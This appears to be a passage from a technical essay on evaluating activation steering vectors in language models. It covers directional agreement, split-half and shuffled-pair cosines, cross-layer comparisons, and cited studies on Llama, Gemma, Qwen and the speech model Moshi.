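The pairwise cosine $c$ is the share of a typical difference's squared length that comes from the common component. At $c = 0.25$, the noise has three times the squared length of the common component, and at $c = 0.06$ it has about sixteen times.

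A small $c$ can still be far above chance. With an effective dimension of 50, the cosine between two random differences has a standard deviation of 0.14, but the mean over all 31,125 pairs from 250 examples has a standard deviation of only about 0.0008. With that much data, almost any positive $c$ shows that the differences have something in common, but, as with the politeness vector, it doesn't show what that is.

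The noise averages out of the steering vector but not out of $c$, so a vector can be highly repeatable even when single examples barely agree with it.

The model also assumes a single common component. The earlier mixture of $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ gives $c \approx 0.5$ and $m \approx 0.71$, but so does a single signal plus noise of equal squared length. A histogram of the pairwise cosines distinguishes the two cases, since the mixture produces only zeros and ones, while a single signal in a space of high effective dimension produces values clustered around 0.5.

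### Agreement and steering success in Llama 2

Braun and colleagues tested whether directional agreement predicts how well a vector steers. They used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and 36 multiple-choice datasets, each covering one behaviour, such as preferring small immediate rewards to larger delayed ones. For each dataset they built a CAA vector at layer 13 from 250 examples, added it with a multiplier of 1, and tested it on 500 other questions. They measured the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the answer that matches the behaviour minus its score for the other answer. They recorded how much steering raised this difference on average and the fraction of questions where it lowered it.

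The average effect was positive, but steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the questions. This fraction ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets, and at 50% the vector is no more reliable than chance.

Directional agreement, measured as $m$, was highest in the datasets that steered best. In the six least steerable datasets, the differences were scattered, and some were at right angles to the vector. Across all 36 datasets, those with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer questions shifted the wrong way. Braun reports in a longer thesis on these experiments that both rank correlations were statistically significant. Including the tested examples in the vectors sets a floor on $m$, but with 250 examples that floor is 0.06, which is too low to matter much.

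Braun's thesis also divides the length of each activation difference by the length of the steering vector, which indicates how strongly the differences agree. The average ratio was about 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. For differences of equal length, this ratio is $1/m$, which implies that $m$ was about 0.5 and $c$ about 0.25 in the most steerable datasets, and that $m$ was below 0.25 and $c$ below 0.06 in the least steerable. The examples therefore share a direction only in a fairly weak sense, since even for the most steerable behaviours, only about a quarter of a typical difference's squared length lies along the steering vector.

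Part of the correlation between agreement and effect size may come from vector length. When differences disagree, they cancel in the mean and leave a short vector, so a multiplier of 1 moves the hidden state less and has a smaller effect even if the direction is equally good. Steering with vectors scaled to the same length would remove this problem. The fraction of questions shifted the wrong way also correlated with agreement, and vector length affects it less because lengthening a vector mostly changes the size of a shift rather than its sign.

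Low agreement may mean that the model has no coherent direction for the behaviour, but Braun and colleagues also mention that the training examples may fail to bring out the behaviour consistently. Low agreement is therefore evidence against a particular vector and dataset, and a cleaner dataset might still reveal a shared direction for the same behaviour.

### Separability along the steering vector

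Braun and colleagues tested a second predictor, the discriminability index $d'$. They projected the hidden states onto the line through the mean of the positive states (those with the matching answer) and the mean of the negative ones. The steering vector points along this line. If $\bar p^+$ and $\bar p^-$ are the mean positions of the two groups on the line, and $s_+$ and $s_-$ their standard deviations, then

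$$d' = \frac{\lvert\bar p^+ - \bar p^-\rvert}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(s_+^2 + s_-^2\right)}}.$$

The two groups formed tight, separate clusters in the most steerable datasets and overlapped in the least steerable ones. Agreement and $d'$ both predicted the size and reliability of the steering effect, and they correlated with each other.

$c$ and $d'$ needn't agree, because they are affected by different kinds of noise. Suppose the two members of every pair differ by exactly one unit along the vector, but the topic of the question shifts both members together along the vector, with a standard deviation of 3. The differences are identical, so $c$ is 1, yet the two groups overlap heavily and $d'$ is only 0.33. Noise at right angles to the vector lowers the cosines but leaves $d'$ unchanged.

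Like $m$, $d'$ is too high if the researcher computes it on the examples that built the vector. Even when two independent groups of $N$ hidden states have no real difference between them, this $d'$ is about $\sqrt{2\,\text{PR}/N}$, where PR is the participation ratio. With 250 examples per group, that is 0.63 when PR is 50 and 2.7 when PR is 940. The value is lower for pairs that share a question, because the topic cancels out of the vector, but held-out examples are still safer.

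Braun also trained two kinds of linear classifier to separate positive from negative states. The directions they learned did so almost completely, even in datasets where the two groups overlapped along the steering vector. This is only weak evidence that a better direction exists, because Braun measured the separation on the training points. With 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, some direction will nearly always separate any two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random.

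### Newer models and free-form text

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) repeats the test on six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Bhattarai and Alhanai used 38 multiple-choice datasets: 26 on personality and attitudes, 5 on truthfulness and 7 on safety. They computed each vector from half of a dataset and tested it on the other half. They measured steerability as the slope of the average logit difference against the multiplier. Within each model, they treated every combination of dataset and layer as one data point and computed the correlation between steerability and $m$.

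| Model | Correlation of $m$ with steerability | Correlation of signal-to-noise ratio with steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 | 0.75 |

The correlations held after Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for layer and for dataset, so they did not arise merely because some layers or datasets score high on everything. Across all models, the correlation for $m$ was 0.68 with the control for layer and 0.65 with the control for dataset. The effect that Braun and colleagues found is therefore not specific to Llama 2.

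The signal-to-noise ratio in the table is the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance of the positive states plus that of the negative states. The mechanical problem also applies to this ratio, because a longer vector has both a higher ratio and more effect per unit of the multiplier. Bhattarai and Alhanai checked this on the personality datasets and found that the ratio predicted steerability better than the squared length alone in five of the six models, so length is probably not the whole explanation.

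They also built artificial hidden states with a known feature direction. Across 6,000 runs, $m$ had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the cosine between the steering vector and the true direction. But only the target feature differed systematically between the two groups, so noise was the only possible source of error. The experiment shows that agreement tracks how precisely a vector recovers the common component, not whether that component is the intended concept.

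There is much less evidence for free-form text. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) used a judge model to label free-form answers and found low success rates overall, with large differences between concepts. Steering towards low-level features such as emoji use or punctuation style succeeded least often. Directional agreement would have to predict such differences to be useful outside multiple-choice tests. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a measure close to $d'$ for two traits. The aligned and misaligned states, projected onto the steering vector, barely overlapped for dismissiveness but partly overlapped for dishonesty. Two traits are too few to establish a correlation with steering success.

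Agreement among differences may not always mean that steering will work. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared vectors that were meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect what influenced its answer. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different datasets had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64, but steering with them had no effect. Each of these vectors is an average over many examples, which removes most of the noise, so their cosines would be higher than those between single examples from the same data.

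Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, suggests one way this can happen. He applied the model's final output step directly to hidden states from earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens, and measured how often the correct next token ranked first. Across 24 pairs of concepts, the best accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the steering effect in five models. For sequences such as the days of the week, a small trained network could read the answer from layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B with 91% accuracy, but steering at layer 13 had no effect and worked only near the end of the network. Directional agreement is measured from the hidden states at one layer, so it doesn't show what later layers do with the direction. Billa's tasks all had one-token answers, which suit the logit lens particularly well.

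### Two regions and shared answer tokens

High agreement can also arise without any consistent change within the pairs. If all the positive states lie in one region and all the negative states in another, subtracting any negative state from any positive state gives roughly the same direction, even if the two come from different pairs.

The answer token can create such regions. If the matching answer is always "A", the differences agree because they all contain "A minus B". Balancing the letters removes this component from the steering vector, as described earlier, but it remains in the single differences as noise. Let $t$ be the letter component, at right angles to $\mu$, and suppose $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 = 1$, $\lVert t\rVert^2 = 4$ and $\sigma^2 = 5$. If the matching answer is always "A", $c$ is (1 + 4)/10, or 0.5. If it is "A" half the time, $c$ is about 0.1, even though the behaviour contributes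 the same amount to the differences in both cases.

When the letters are balanced, one can measure the size of this effect by splitting the pairwise cosines according to whether the two examples have the same matching letter. The expected cosine here is 0.5 for pairs with the same letter and (1 − 4)/10, or −0.3, for pairs with opposite letters. Half their sum, 0.1, is the share of squared length that comes from $\mu$, and half their difference, 0.4, is the share that comes from the letters. The letters were the main source of disagreement, but a reader who saw only the overall mean of 0.1 might have concluded that the behaviour had no clear direction.

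Tan and colleagues found that models' preferences for particular answer tokens explain why steering shifts the answers to some questions the wrong way, even when the training data is balanced. Braun considers this one case of a more general problem, in which the differences diverge for any reason and their mean approximates them poorly.

### Fournier and colleagues on word pairs

The two-region problem is older than steering. Researchers used to test word vectors with analogies, checking for instance whether "Paris" minus "France" pointed the same way as "Beijing" minus "China". Fournier and colleagues objected that country names may occupy one region and city names another. If so, "Paris" minus "China" would point in much the same direction, and the vectors would encode the difference between countries and cities but not which city is the capital of which country.

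Fournier and colleagues proposed two scores to separate these possibilities. The offset concentration score is the mean pairwise cosine of the differences within one relation, which is the $c$ defined above. The pairing consistency score compares the true pairs with shuffled ones. They kept the first words in place, reassigned the second words at random so that no true pair remained, and recomputed all the pairwise cosines. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen cosine from the true pairs is higher than one from the shuffled pairs, averaged over 50 shuffles. It is 0.5 if the pairing makes no difference and 1 if every true cosine is higher than every shuffled one.

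They applied both scores to 40 relations of 50 word pairs each, using a standard set of word2vec vectors. The table gives the averages for the four types of relation. The mismatched pairs combine first words from one relation with second words from another relation of the same type.

| Type of relation | Concentration, true pairs | Concentration, shuffled pairs | Concentration, mismatched pairs | Pairing consistency, true pairs |
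|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (singular and plural) | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.147 | 0.851 |
| Derivation (word formation) | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.120 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic (country and capital) | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.260 | 0.559 |
| Lexical (synonyms and antonyms) | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.093 | 0.539 |

The encyclopedic relations show why concentration alone is misleading. Their true pairs agreed better than those of the derivational relations, but most of that agreement came from the regions. Shuffling the pairs removed only about a seventh of it, and the shuffled pairs still agreed more than the true derivational pairs. For inflection, shuffling removed more than 60% of the agreement. When Fournier and colleagues drew both words of every pair at random from the vocabulary, concentration was zero, so the agreement in the shuffled pairs came from the regions, not chance.

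### Shuffling the pairs of a steering dataset

The same test works for steering data. A researcher needs both hidden states of every example, not just their difference.

1. Divide the examples into groups according to which answer token matches the behaviour. Otherwise some shuffled pairs will subtract one "A" from another, and the letter component will differ between true and shuffled pairs.
2. Compute the differences for the true pairs and their mean pairwise cosine, $c_{\text{true}}$.
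3. Within each group, keep the positive states in place and reassign the negative states at random, so that none stays with its own question. Compute the new differences and their mean pairwise cosine.
4. Repeat step 3 at least 50 times and average the results to get $c_{\text{shuffled}}$.
5. Check that the mean difference is the same for every shuffle. If it changes, there is a mistake in the code.

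Step 5 works because the steering vector is the mean of the positive states minus the mean of the negative states, and reassigning partners changes neither mean. The shuffled vector therefore steers exactly as well as the original. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) notes that averaging pair by pair gives the same vector as subtracting the two means, but lets the researcher inspect each pair. Shuffling tests whether the single differences agree, so it cannot improve a vector or show that it fails.

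Researchers sometimes shuffle the prompt instead of the pairs. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes translation prompts in which the Spanish words trade places, so that "dog" goes with "gato". The model then processes a different text and produces new hidden states. Pair shuffling keeps the same hidden states and changes only which ones the researcher subtracts from each other.

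The result of shuffling is harder to interpret for steering data than for word vectors. Shuffling leaves $v$ unchanged, and with many examples the average dot product between two differences stays close to $\lVert v\rVert^2$. The mean cosine can therefore fall substantially only if the shuffled differences are longer than the true ones, which happens when the two members of a true pair share something that subtraction removes. Fournier and colleagues found this pattern in word vectors, where relations with more similar partners also had higher pairing consistency. That finding was informative because "France" and "Paris" need not have had anything in common, whereas the two prompts of a CAA pair are identical up to the answer token, so their activations almost certainly have much in common.

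Suppose the common component has squared length 1, the noise within pairs has variance 3, and the content of the question adds a variance of 6 to each hidden state. This content cancels in the difference between the two members of a true pair, so $c_{\text{true}}$ is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. The members of a shuffled pair come from different questions, so their content adds a variance of 12 to the difference, and $c_{\text{shuffled}}$ is 1/(1 + 3 + 12), or about 0.06. A large drop like this shows that the pairing works as intended and that the agreement reflects more than a distance between two regions, but it does not identify the common component.

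If $c_{\text{true}}$ and $c_{\text{shuffled}}$ are both high and nearly equal, the pairing adds almost nothing to the agreement. The hidden states at the answer token may contain little about the question, or the regions may be so far apart that the question hardly affects the differences. The vector may still steer well, but the agreement is not evidence that the model makes the same change in each example. The researcher should look for what separates the regions, starting with the answer token.

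If agreement is near zero for both the true and the shuffled pairs, the differences have hardly any common component for shuffling to explain. If the shuffled pairs agree more than the true ones, the members of a pair probably vary in opposite directions. This could happen if some questions offer two extreme options and others two mild ones, because the extreme options would push the positive and negative states further apart.

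Bhattarai and Alhanai's signal-to-noise ratio uses only the means and variances of the two groups, so shuffling the pairs does not change it. For large samples, $c_{\text{shuffled}}$ is approximately the ratio divided by one plus the ratio. In their six models, the ratio predicted steerability about as well as $m$, which does depend on the pairing. A researcher who only wants to predict whether a vector will steer can therefore probably do without the pairs, although a drop in agreement after shuffling still gives information about the individual examples.

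## Stability across samples, prompts and layers

Agreement among single examples is evidence that a steering vector is shared across them. To test whether the vector is repeatable, a researcher has to rebuild it with different examples, different prompt wording or at a different layer, and measure the cosine between the two versions. The chance level and the meaning of a low cosine depend on which of these was changed.

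### Split-half cosine

The split-half cosine is the cosine between two steering vectors, each computed from a different random half of the examples, with $n$ examples per half. It is usually averaged over many random divisions.

In the signal-plus-noise model used earlier, averaging $n$ activation differences leaves the common component $\mu$ unchanged and reduces the average squared length of the noise from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2/n$. The two halves have independent noise, so the dot product of their vectors averages $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, and the expected split-half cosine is

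$$s_n \approx \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \sigma^2/n}.$$

For $n = 1$ this is the pairwise cosine $c$. Writing the noise in terms of $c$ gives

$$s_n \approx \frac{nc}{1 + (n-1)c}.$$

Psychologists know this as the Spearman–Brown formula and use it to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when they add questions.

| Pairwise cosine $c$ | $n = 10$ | $n = 50$ | $n = 100$ | $n = 250$ |
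|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

If the differences from single examples have a pairwise cosine similarity of only 0.05, the vectors computed from two halves of 250 examples still have a cosine similarity of 0.93. The vector from all 500 examples has an expected cosine similarity of 0.98 with $\mu$, even though 95% of a typical difference's squared length is unrelated to $\mu$.

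The examples may not share even a weak direction, as in the earlier mixture of two directions. If they fall into 20 equally common groups whose directions are at right angles to one another, two random examples belong to the same group one time in 20. $c$ is then again 0.05, and the averages of two halves of 250 examples each again have a cosine of 0.93. A high split-half cosine therefore shows that the average is repeatable, but not that the examples share a direction.

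A low split-half cosine shows that much of the vector is noise, so any other cosine computed with that vector will be unreliable. The behaviour may still have a direction that more data would reveal. Raising the split-half cosine from 0.5 to 0.9 takes nine times as many examples.

### Overlapping samples and shared templates

The chance level is zero only if the halves have no examples in common. If two samples of size $n$ share a fraction $f$ of their examples, they also share some of their noise, and the expected cosine rises to

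$$s_n + f(1 - s_n).$$

Two random samples of 500 from a pool of 1,000 share 250 examples on average. The steering vectors computed from them would have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 even if the activation differences of individual examples were unrelated.

Examples that are similar but not identical can also inflate the split-half cosine. Researchers often generate questions from templates, and a random division puts questions from the same template into both halves. Suppose there are 25 templates with ten questions each, and each activation difference is the sum of a template-specific part and noise, both with a squared length of 5. Suppose also that the template parts are at right angles, so no direction is common to all the examples. If each half contains five questions from every template, both vectors contain the same average of the template parts, with squared length 5/25, or 0.2.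 The noise adds 5/125, or 0.04, so the split-half cosine is 0.2/0.24, or about 0.83. Assigning whole templates to one half or the other lowers it to about zero. The same precaution makes sense for questions that share a topic or an author.

### Convergence in Llama 2

Braun and colleagues report that their CAA vectors for Llama 2 Chat became more consistent as they used more data. Vectors from random samples of 5 to 30 examples varied widely, while those from samples of 200 to 500 had cosine similarities above 0.99. The larger samples probably overlapped, since each dataset has only 1,000 examples and Braun and colleagues don't say that the samples were disjoint.

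The formula suggests that 0.99 is too high for some of the 36 datasets. The lengths of the activation differences implied that $c$ was about 0.25 in the most steerable datasets and below 0.06 in the least steerable. For separate halves of 250, these values predict a split-half cosine of 0.99 for the most steerable datasets and at most 0.94 for the least. If the halves overlapped by a quarter, the lower figure would rise only to 0.96. I therefore read 0.99 as typical of the more coherent datasets.

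Braun also reports in his thesis that convergence reflects steerability. The formula predicts this, because higher agreement among the differences means faster convergence, and agreement correlates with steerability. Convergence speed and directional agreement are therefore not independent evidence, since both mostly measure the signal-to-noise ratio.

### Seven prompt types for the same behaviours

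A vector that is stable across samples may still depend on how the researcher posed the questions. Braun and colleagues tested this by building vectors for the same behaviours with seven prompt types, which combine three ingredients:

- an answer letter at the end of the prompt, as in standard CAA
- an instruction that encourages or discourages the behaviour
- five worked examples that do the same

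Without the answer letter, the contrast comes from the instruction or the worked examples, and the hidden state comes from the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. Each vector comes from 250 examples, and all of the vectors were tested on the same plain questions.

All seven prompt types shifted the answers towards the target behaviour on average, and none was clearly better than the others. Datasets that steered well with one prompt type also tended to steer well with the rest. But the vectors often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between prompt types ranging from 0.07 to 0.86.

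Noise could lower these cosines even if the underlying directions were identical. If two vectors have independent noise and split-half cosines $s_1$ and $s_2$ at the sample sizes used, then

$$\text{expected cosine} \approx \cos(\mu_1, \mu_2)\,\sqrt{s_1 s_2}.$$

With five examples and $c = 0.25$, each $s$ is 0.63, so two prompt types with the same direction would show a cosine of only 0.63. With 250 examples, the square root is close to 1, so noise cannot explain a cosine of 0.07. The prompt types also used the same questions, which would tend to make their noise more alike and raise the cosines.

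If the effective dimension is 50, a cosine of 0.07 is only half a standard deviation from zero, so it may be no higher than chance.

At least two explanations could reconcile the low cosines with the similar steering. The vectors may share a small component that produces all of the steering effect. If each vector is a common part plus a part specific to its prompt type, and the vectors have equal length, a cosine of 0.07 means that the common part supplies 7% of the squared length. Its length is still about a quarter of the whole vector's, which might be enough to steer. Alternatively, the parts specific to each prompt type may also steer, in which case the behaviour alone does not identify a single direction.

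One could test this by splitting one vector into its projection onto the other and the remainder, then steering with each, scaled to the same length. If only the projection works, the shared component is the better candidate for the feature, and the original vectors consisted mostly of something else. If the remainder works as well, the vectors from the two prompt types produce the behaviour in at least partly different ways. Either result would undermine the claim that a vector built from one prompt type is the model's direction for the behaviour.

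### Cues and datasets in chain-of-thought steering

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* varies both the content and the form of the prompts. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, and tried to steer them towards mentioning the cue in their written reasoning. The cue was a remark attributed to a Stanford professor, a block of metadata, a hint about the grading code or an improper insider tip. The questions came from GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) and BBH (mixed reasoning tasks).

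For each setting, the researchers computed a vector by taking the mean hidden state of responses that mentioned the cue and subtracting the mean for responses that ignored it. The table compares these vectors in Gemma-3 12B, the only one of the three models in which steering reliably worked. The researchers compared vectors for different cues on GPQA, and vectors for different datasets using the professor cue.

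| Vectors compared | Layers | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Professor and insider tip | 15 and 41 | 0.82 |
| Professor and metadata | 15 and 12 | 0.65 |
| Metadata and insider tip | 12 and 41 | 0.49 |
| Grading hint and each other cue | 7 and 12–41 | −0.20 to −0.13 |
| GPQA and MMLU | 15 and 10 | 0.78 |
| BBH and GPQA | 3 and 15 | 0.15 |
| BBH and MMLU | 3 and 10 | 0.04 |

A vector computed from all three datasets combined had cosines of 0.91 with the GPQA vector and 0.72 with the MMLU vector, but it shares training data with both. The cosine of 0.78 between the GPQA and MMLU vectors is therefore better evidence that the direction is stable across datasets.

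The BBH vector aligned with neither of the other two, but it still made the model mention the cue more often on MMLU. More generally, a vector's effect depended mainly on where the researchers applied it. When they used a vector outside its own setting, its effect correlated strongly with the effect of the new setting's own vector (0.87 across cues and 0.97 across datasets), but barely with its effect in its original setting (0.11 and 0.22). Shared test questions inflate the higher correlations, but the pattern held in a control that used separate halves of the questions.

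Even vectors for the same cue and layer could be nearly orthogonal. The researchers also trained vectors by gradient descent to make suitable responses more probable. These had effects similar to those of the mean-difference vectors, but the cosine similarities between the two kinds were at most 0.04 in absolute value.

Some of the low cosines in the table may be due to noise. The responses that mentioned a cue and those that ignored it came from different questions, so the content of the questions did not cancel out, whereas it does in CAA. In the earlier example with a common component of 1, within-pair noise of 3 and question content of 6 per hidden state, the vectors from two halves of 100 each would have a cosine of 0.97 with CAA pairs but 0.87 with unpaired responses. Some groups in the GPQA settings had as few as 41 responses. A split-half cosine for each vector would show how much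 of the disagreement is noise.

The vectors also come from different layers. The researchers chose the layer for each vector separately, by training a linear classifier at every layer to detect whether a response mentioned the cue. On GPQA the best classifiers were only modestly better than chance, so the choice of layer was partly luck. The vectors that aligned with none of the others all came from early layers, between 1 and 7. But distance between layers doesn't fully explain the differences in alignment, because the highest cosine in the table is between vectors from layers 15 and 41.

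The researchers also built vectors from synthetic responses and compared them at one common layer. Across cues, these vectors had an average cosine of 0.88 in both Gemma-3 12B and Gemma-3 4B. The original vectors' cosines in Gemma-3 4B had ranged from −0.84 to 0.23. Using a common layer probably raised the cosines, but the synthetic responses followed templates, which may also have made the vectors more similar. Steering had almost no effect in Gemma-3 4B, so high cosines did not accompany successful steering there or in Qwen-3.5 9B.

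### Carry-over between layers

Vectors from neighbouring layers match partly by construction. Let $d_l$ be the CAA vector at layer $l$, and let $u_l$ be the mean difference in that layer's output between the matching and non-matching prompts. Since each layer adds its output to the residual stream,

$$d_l = d_{l-1} + u_l.$$

The vector at layer 14 therefore contains the whole of the vector at layer 13, minus anything that layer 14 cancels. Suppose the layers between $l$ and a later layer $m$ add a total of $U$, which is at right angles to $d_l$. Then

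$$\cos(d_l, d_m) = \frac{\lVert d_l\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert d_l\rVert^2 + \lVert U\rVert^2}} = \frac{\lVert d_l\rVert}{\lVert d_m\rVert}.$$

If each layer adds a piece half as long as $d_l$, at right angles to everything before it, the cosine between $d_l$ and the resulting vector is 0.89 after one layer, 0.71 after four and 0.50 after twelve. The cosine falls even though no layer adds anything along $d_l$, so the ratio of the length of $d_l$ to that of the later vector is a better baseline than zero. Later layers reinforced the earlier direction if the cosine is above this ratio, and partly cancelled it if the cosine is below.

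The residual stream carries noise as well as signal from one layer to the next. A vector computed from ten examples may be mostly noise and still have a cosine of 0.9 with the vector from the next layer, because both contain the same noise. A high cosine between layers is therefore not evidence that a vector is repeatable across samples. One can measure this effect by randomly flipping the sign of each example's activation difference, using the same flips at both layers, and recomputing the vectors. This removes most of the component that the examples share. If the cosine between layers stays as high as before, carry-over is enough to explain the original match.

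### Comparing layer updates

Comparing the updates $u_l$ and $u_m$ is more informative than comparing the accumulated vectors. The researcher records the hidden states before and after each layer and subtracts the earlier state from the later one. Carry-over no longer raises the cosine, so a high value means that the two layers added vectors with similar directions to the residual stream.

Both updates should come from the same examples, so that each subtraction gives the layer's output exactly. If the vectors come from different samples, the updates of adjacent layers, $d_l - d_{l-1}$ and $d_{l+1} - d_l$, have the shared-reference problem described earlier, and the noise in $d_l$ makes their cosine too low.

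A layer's update can still mix new information from the prompt with the layer's response to a difference already present in its input. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, separate these two effects for models that receive an instruction in the prompt, such as one to be sycophantic. They run the same response with and without the instruction. The accumulated effect at a layer is the total difference between the two sets of hidden states. The local effect is what the layer itself takes from the instruction. To measure it, they give the layer the hidden states from the run with the instruction, but replace those of the instruction's own tokens with hidden states from an unsteered run, and calculate the resulting change in the layer's output.

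In two Llama models and one Qwen model, Heyman and Vandeputte found that layers with almost no local effect beyond the first few tokens of the question alternated with more active layers. For eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the layer that earlier work had chosen for steering was either the last one with a large local effect or the one right after it. They measured the sizes of these effects here, rather than their directions. But if later layers take little new information from the instruction, a high cosine between vectors from those layers is weak evidence that each represents the trait independently.

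### Early shifts and later steering vectors

Carry-over does not guarantee that vectors trained separately for each layer will match. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained such vectors for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. Vectors at many different layers improved accuracy by similar amounts.

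They then tested whether later layers turn an early layer's vector into the vectors trained at those layers. They added the vector for one layer, recorded how the hidden states shifted at every later layer, and compared each shift with the vector trained at that layer. In Qwen, the shift from the layer-12 vector had a cosine of 0.56 with the layer-13 vector, 0.31 with the layer-15 vector and 0.10 with the layer-19 vector. In Llama, the cosine was only 0.25 after one layer. Shifts from early layers were nearly at right angles to the vectors trained at much later layers.

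The shifts stayed partly consistent across tokens, however. In Qwen, the shift at a single token had a cosine of at least 0.8 with the average shift one layer after the injection. This fell to about 0.3 at its lowest and rose again towards the end of the network. Some of this consistency is automatic, since every token receives the same vector and the residual stream carries it forward. At a cosine of 0.3, the average shift accounts for only about 9% of a typical shift's squared length, so most of the change at that point varied from token to token.

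One explanation is that many directions at each layer would have the same effect and training happened to find unrelated ones. Sinii and colleagues tested this by training additional vectors at layers 14 and 15, constrained to be orthogonal to the original. None matched its performance, and accuracy fell with each additional vector. They conclude that steering at different layers relies on different learned mechanisms.

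Vectors that looked unrelated where Sinii and colleagues added them had much more similar effects at the end of the network. In Qwen, the average final-layer shifts produced by vectors from different layers had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another. The exception was the last layer's own vector, whose shift had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the others. Norm-matched random vectors would be a useful control, because later layers might push many different disturbances in the same direction.

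A feature can be coherent even if its directions at different layers have a low cosine, because a layer can move information from one direction to another without losing any of it. If a feature appears as $(1, 0)$ and the next layer adds $(-1, 1)$ when the feature is present, the feature becomes $(0, 1)$. The cosine between the two directions is zero, but anyone who knows the new direction can read the feature just as well as before.

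A low cosine between vectors from different layers contradicts only the stronger claim that the model keeps the concept in the same direction throughout, because the coherent-feature claim concerns one layer at a time. To test whether two layers represent the same feature, researchers should trace the early vector's effect forward to the later layer and compare it with the later vector's effect on the same hidden states. If the two effects were no more alike than those of norm-matched random vectors, that would be much better evidence against a common feature than a low cosine between the vectors.

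## Patterns of similarity among several steering vectors

The checks so far compare versions of a vector for a single behaviour, and a vector can pass all of them without being specific to that behaviour. The politeness vector that encoded length would still match a version built from new data. If a team also built vectors for enthusiasm and helpfulness from replies that happened to be longer than their alternatives, those vectors would pass the same check, but the team could detect the problem by comparing all three, because they would also match one another.

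### Self-match and rival match

A steering vector that is specific to its concept should match a second vector for that concept better than it matches the vectors for other concepts. To test this, a researcher splits the data into halves A and B and builds a vector for every concept from each half. The self-match of concept $e$ is its split-half cosine, $\cos(v_e^A, v_e^B)$. The rival match is the highest cosine between $v_e^A$ and the half-B vector of any other concept. The margin is the self-match minus the rival match.

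The rival emotion's vector also has to come from the other half of the data. Anger and surprise vectors from the same half may share speakers, questions or neutral prompts, which raises their cosine similarity but not the similarity between anger vectors from different halves.

Noise shrinks the margin. If every concept has the same split-half cosine $s$, noise multiplies the rival match by $s$, as in the earlier formula for prompt types. For two concepts with underlying directions $\mu_e$ and $\mu_f$, the expected margin is therefore

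$$s\,\bigl(1 - \cos(\mu_e, \mu_f)\bigr).$$

If the underlying directions of two concepts have a cosine of 0.5, the margin is therefore 0.45 when $s$ is 0.9, but only 0.10 when $s$ is 0.2. Dividing the rival match by the self-match cancels $s$ and gives an estimate of the underlying cosine.

### Emotion vectors in Moshi

Kuli (2026), in the single-author preprint *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, made this comparison in Moshi, a speech model that listens and speaks at the same time. The data were recordings of ten speakers in angry, happy, sad, surprised and neutral voices. Kuli fed 800 clips per emotion through Moshi's own output channel to put the model in the state of producing that speech. Each emotion's vector was the mean hidden state near the end of its clips minus the mean for the neutral clips.

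Kuli then rebuilt the vectors from two groups of five speakers and compared them at layer 24. Angry had a self-match of 0.65 and a rival match of 0.60, while happy had 0.60 and 0.59. The rival in both cases was surprise. The margin for sad was 0.58. Dividing rival match by self-match gives 0.92 for angry and 0.98 for happy, so the underlying directions of the three high-arousal (excited) emotions, angry, happy and surprise, may be almost the same.

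The small margins have no error bars. Ten speakers can form two groups of five in 126 ways, and averaging over all 126 splits would show whether the margin of 0.05 differs from zero. The margin for sad is large enough that error bars hardly matter.

When all ten speakers contributed to every vector, the cosines between different emotions were about 50% higher. Kuli attributes the difference to speaker identity. But vectors from the same speakers also have the same neutral recordings subtracted, so the shared-reference effect could explain some of the difference.

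Kuli steered Moshi by adding each vector at layers 0, 8 and 24 while the model spoke 720 emotionally neutral sentences. The wording was fixed, so only the delivery could change. A separate classifier then scored the audio for each emotion.

| Vector added | Score for that emotion | Score of real speech | Strongest other emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.18 | 0.72 | happy, 0.33 |
| Happy | 0.48 | 0.63 | surprise, 0.28 |
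| Sad | 0.65 | 0.45 | happy, 0.04 |
| Surprise | 0.14 | 0.46 | happy, 0.46 |

The sad vector, which had a large margin, produced speech that the classifier labelled as sad. The angry and surprise vectors mostly produced speech that it labelled as happy. The pattern was similar when Moshi generated its own words. However, the margin does not fully explain these results. Happy had the smallest margin Kuli gives, yet it still reached 76% of the score of real happy speech. The angry vector's nearest other emotion was surprise, but its speech was mostly labelled as happy. Only one of the four emotions has a large margin, so the evidence that margins predict steering rests on a single case.

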